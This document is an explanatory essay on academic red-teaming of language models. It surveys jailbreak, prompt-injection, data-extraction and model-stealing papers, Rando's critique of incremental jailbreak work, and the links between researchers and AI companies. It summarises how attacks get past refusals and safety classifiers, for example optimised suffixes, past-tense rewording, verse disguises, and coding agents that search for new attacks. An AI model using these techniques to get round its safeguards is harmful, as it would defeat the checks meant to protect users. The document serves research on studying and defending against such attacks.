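The table lists twelve influential or recent studies. In two of them, *Claudini* (2026) and *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents searched for the attacks.

| Paper | Affiliations | Access used | Queries or computing | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Berkeley | Text | Under 3,000 queries in the main test | NIST uses their two terms |
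| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Saarland University, CISPA, a security company | Text, through Bing Chat | Queries only | Named indirect prompt injection |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Bosch | Open weights, then text | 256,000 evaluations per search, on GPUs | Became a standard test attack |
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 | University of Pennsylvania | Text, plus an attacking model | Up to 90 queries per request | Basis for TAP and later methods |
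| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Stanford, IBM | Fine-tuning service, open weights | Under $0.20 to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo | Helped establish a risk that the EU code names |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Google DeepMind, five universities | Text | $200 in queries, three weeks on 176 processor cores | OpenAI blocked repeated words |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, three universities | Log-probabilities, token biasing | $1 to $800 per model | OpenAI and Google changed their APIs |
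| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024 | EPFL | Log-probabilities or prefill | Up to 10,000 steps per restart | Anthropic cited it in its classifier paper |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2026 | Stanford, Yale | Text | Up to $135 per book | None documented |
| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | FAR.AI | Text | Several hundred thousand prompts | Public ranking of four models |
| *Claudini*, 2026 | MATS, Imperial College London, institutes in Tübingen | Open weights | GPU cluster | None documented |
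| Mao and colleagues, 2026 | City University of Hong Kong, Fudan University | Coding agents running three other companies' models | 1,228 attack trials | None documented |

Universities alone produced five of the twelve papers, and another five had co-authors from companies. Of the other two, one came from FAR.AI, a nonprofit, and *Claudini* came from a team that combined a university with research institutes and a training program. A different selection would give different counts, but company staff clearly had a large part in what people call academic attack research.

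The two clearest product changes followed papers with Google DeepMind co-authors. Company researchers may choose more consequential targets, or other companies may take them more seriously. Finlayson and colleagues reached the idea behind the width attack independently, so company researchers were not essential to it, but the team that included OpenAI staff also got its figures confirmed.

Zou's team and the *Claudini* team needed open weights to run their searches. Nasr's team also needed a huge collection of web text, and both Nasr's and Carlini's teams checked their methods on open models first. Research on closed models therefore depends partly on other developers continuing to release open ones.

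### Rando's case against more jailbreak papers

Javier Rando has worked on several of the attacks and contests described earlier. In his 2025 essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, he argued that jailbreak research had come to resemble work on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for slightly better scores. The early papers were valuable because they showed that refusals fail when someone manipulates the input, and that a program can find such inputs. Many later papers raise the success rate of a known technique by a few points. Researchers testing a defense still tend to use the original GCG attack, which suggests they had little use for its improved versions.

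*Do not write that jailbreak paper* contrasts this with research on the buffer overflow, a software flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. After the first well-known paper on exploiting it, researchers did not publish hundreds of variations. The influential work introduced defenses or fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw.

In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando gives three tests for a worthwhile paper:

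- It should break a model or defense that its makers claim is robust, using requests that the model's policy actually forbids.
- It should reveal a new weakness. Another fictional scenario or encoding doesn't count, and neither does a small change that gets around a patch.
- It should explore new ways to attack new products or kinds of input, such as agents and models that process images.

Rando also prints three replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the responsibility. He agrees but thinks the essay can still make people reflect before they start a project. Another is that incremental papers train people and build a community that may later make a breakthrough. He largely accepts this too, but would rather those people worked on problems where they could make more difference.

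The last reply is that models are getting harder to break. He agrees that they are in practice, but attributes most of the progress to complicated closed systems around the models, and notes that attackers have broken every system in some way.

Rando's tests work well for judging discoveries, and *The Attacker Moves Second* passes them easily because it broke defenses that had seemed robust. But the tests are too strict for measurements. The study of harmful requests in verse used what he might call one more disguise, but it found that the disguise worked far better on Google's models than on Anthropic's. FAR.AI's audit used only known classes of attack, so it wouldn't count as a new discovery, but a buyer or regulator would want to know that these attacks still work on Grok 4.5.

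In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods*, information scientist Haohan Wang says much jailbreak research tests systems in ways people won't try. He wants more work on requests real people would make, such as those about suicide or manipulating a partner. But one of his own group's methods turned a 13-word hacking request into 194 words of dense academic prose, which few ordinary users would write.

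### Simpler problems and their limits

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the criticism to all adversarial research on language models, including defenses, membership inference and attempts to make models forget. They argue that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones with image models, which researchers had not solved either, so another decade of work might produce little progress. They accept attack papers that expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding, and want each paper to state its purpose. A vague definition of harm may be acceptable in a warning about a real product, but scientific work needs a narrow problem on which researchers can measure progress.

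Schwinn and colleagues suggest examples of such problems. A benchmark could test only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which software can detect without a judge. Alternatively, researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret trigger. They would then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack found none, the search method would be at fault. With an ordinary model, the same result might mean that the model is safe.

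*Claudini* offers some evidence that attack methods developed on toy problems can work on harder ones. Its agents developed attack algorithms on three small open models, where the only goal was to make the model output ten random tokens. The best algorithm then succeeded on every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The test was still fairly simple, because the attacker only had to make the model print one word and could use its weights.

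Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that a simplified problem can hide real weaknesses. People discovered, without automated searches, that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense could get past many models. Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-test defenses for language models, because the work costs too much. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested such defenses within the year, but its authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The prediction may still hold for universities working alone.

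### Results that nobody can repeat or explain

A developer can withdraw a closed model before anyone checks a result. Once OpenAI shuts down the GPT-3.5 Turbo line, no outsider can run experiments to find out why suffixes worked so much better on it in Zou and colleagues' tests than in later tests. Developers also change models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out, so two tests under the same model name may not be comparable.

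When an attack stops working, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer improved the model or added a filter. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, an audit of 15 closed models, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often with reasoning turned on, in an otherwise identical evaluation. A researcher who didn't know about the setting could easily credit the drop to better safety training.

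Schwinn and colleagues propose that companies offer research APIs with fixed model versions for guaranteed periods, and share more about their safety systems. Fixed versions would solve much of the repeatability problem, but the companies would have to agree to provide them. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest studying open models, which are steadily improving. That makes results repeatable, but researchers would no longer be testing the product people use.

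### Institutes, companies and agents as competitors

Government institutes and companies can do several things that most universities can't. The UK AI Security Institute employs experienced specialists and can help run contests as large as the agent challenge. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team attacks and tests the company's own models. Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) describes a talk about how Claude had outperformed many human competitors in hacking contests. An in-house team can also test a model before release and see the defenses around it.

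AI agents may threaten incremental attack papers most directly. *Claudini* gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published attack methods and let it write new ones. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests, versus 48% for the best published one. Each trial during the search used about 10¹⁵ computing operations, or roughly ten seconds on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second.

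Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing methods. In a test on a different model, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone (lower is better). Agents can already do much of the work that Rando discourages, but they still depend heavily on human ideas.

Mao and colleagues tried to automate explanation as well. Before their agent writes an attack, it has to state why the attack should work and what evidence would refute that explanation. It keeps an explanation only after repeated confirmation. On new tasks with a single try, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for a version of Microsoft's AUTORISE. The new method's lead was smaller over the benchmarks' own published attacks, which averaged about 37% and did slightly better than the new method on one of the three benchmarks.

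The explanations still seem to matter. Without the agent that reviewed them, success during the search barely changed, but success on new tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points. Repairs based on the explanations lowered attack success on one benchmark by 41 points. Both papers show that universities can use such agents too, but the agents ran mostly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A group that relies on these models needs continued access to products of companies it may want to criticize.

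### From Carnegie Mellon to Gray Swan AI

Successful attack researchers have good reasons to leave academia or start a company. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon, founded Gray Swan AI in 2023 after helping to develop the suffix attack, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. OpenAI became the company's first client within a month of its launch. In May, Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had raised $40 million, had more than 20 customers and had been cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and safeguards.

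Forbes reports that the leading AI laboratories provide most of Gray Swan's revenue. Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board since 2024 and chairs the safety committee that oversees major model releases. He therefore helps oversee one of Gray Swan's customers. This is a good reason to want independent checks of Gray Swan's results on OpenAI's models, though it doesn't show that he has favored either company.

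Other researchers have joined the developers. Rando and Nicholas Carlini list Anthropic as their affiliation on *Position*, while their two co-authors are at ETH Zurich. During the Fable 5 shutdown, the blogger Simon Willison noted reports that Carlini was part of the Anthropic group meeting the Commerce Department. Such moves bring expertise to the teams building the defenses, but leave fewer experienced researchers to criticize the companies from outside.

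Universities may also end up testing products for free. Companies can train their defenses on published jailbreaks, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, without paying the people who found them. Gray Swan's competition platform does pay, but one participant told Forbes that he had earned only $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges, and Gray Swan uses the data to train its commercial attack software. Academics at least get a publication that anyone can use, but those who sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from publishing are much closer to unpaid contractors.

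### Work that suits universities best

Evidence about training data can still be checked after a model is gone. If the model reproduced several thousand words of a novel, anyone can compare the saved output with the book. Companies facing copyright suits have little reason to publish such evidence themselves. The argument applies less to membership inference, which Rando and colleagues also consider infeasible to evaluate properly on large models.

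Better measurements can also outlast the models researchers developed them on. StrongREJECT and the "jailbreak tax" measure whether an answer is useful, which researchers can test on any new model. A US agency could build its own tests on ETH Zurich's AgentDojo. Companies also do this research, as Microsoft's critique of attack success rates shows, but developing a good method doesn't require the largest budget.

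Theory has a similar advantage. The argument that output scores reveal a model's width follows from the shape of the model's final layer, so it will still hold after OpenAI retires the models tested. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell investigate why models fail to separate trusted instructions from a user's text in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, summarized by Willison (2026). An explanation could help developers prevent many attacks, while a new injection prompt might help them block only one.

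Audits across providers are valuable because developers measure resistance to attacks differently. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gives success rates over many attempts, while OpenAI reports resistance to a single attempt. These measures can differ widely for the same model. Gray Swan's automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. In Cisco's audit, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each failed on under 3% of single-turn attacks, but when attacks continued over several turns, Opus 4.5 failed on 11% and GPT-5.4 on 25%.

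FAR.AI and Cisco already run these audits too. Universities' best claim to a lasting advantage is independence, because FAR.AI tests models for several developers and Cisco sells security products. To keep that claim, a university would need funding that doesn't come from the companies it tests. It would also have to repeat the audit whenever a major model comes out, which is harder to fit into academic careers that reward new findings.
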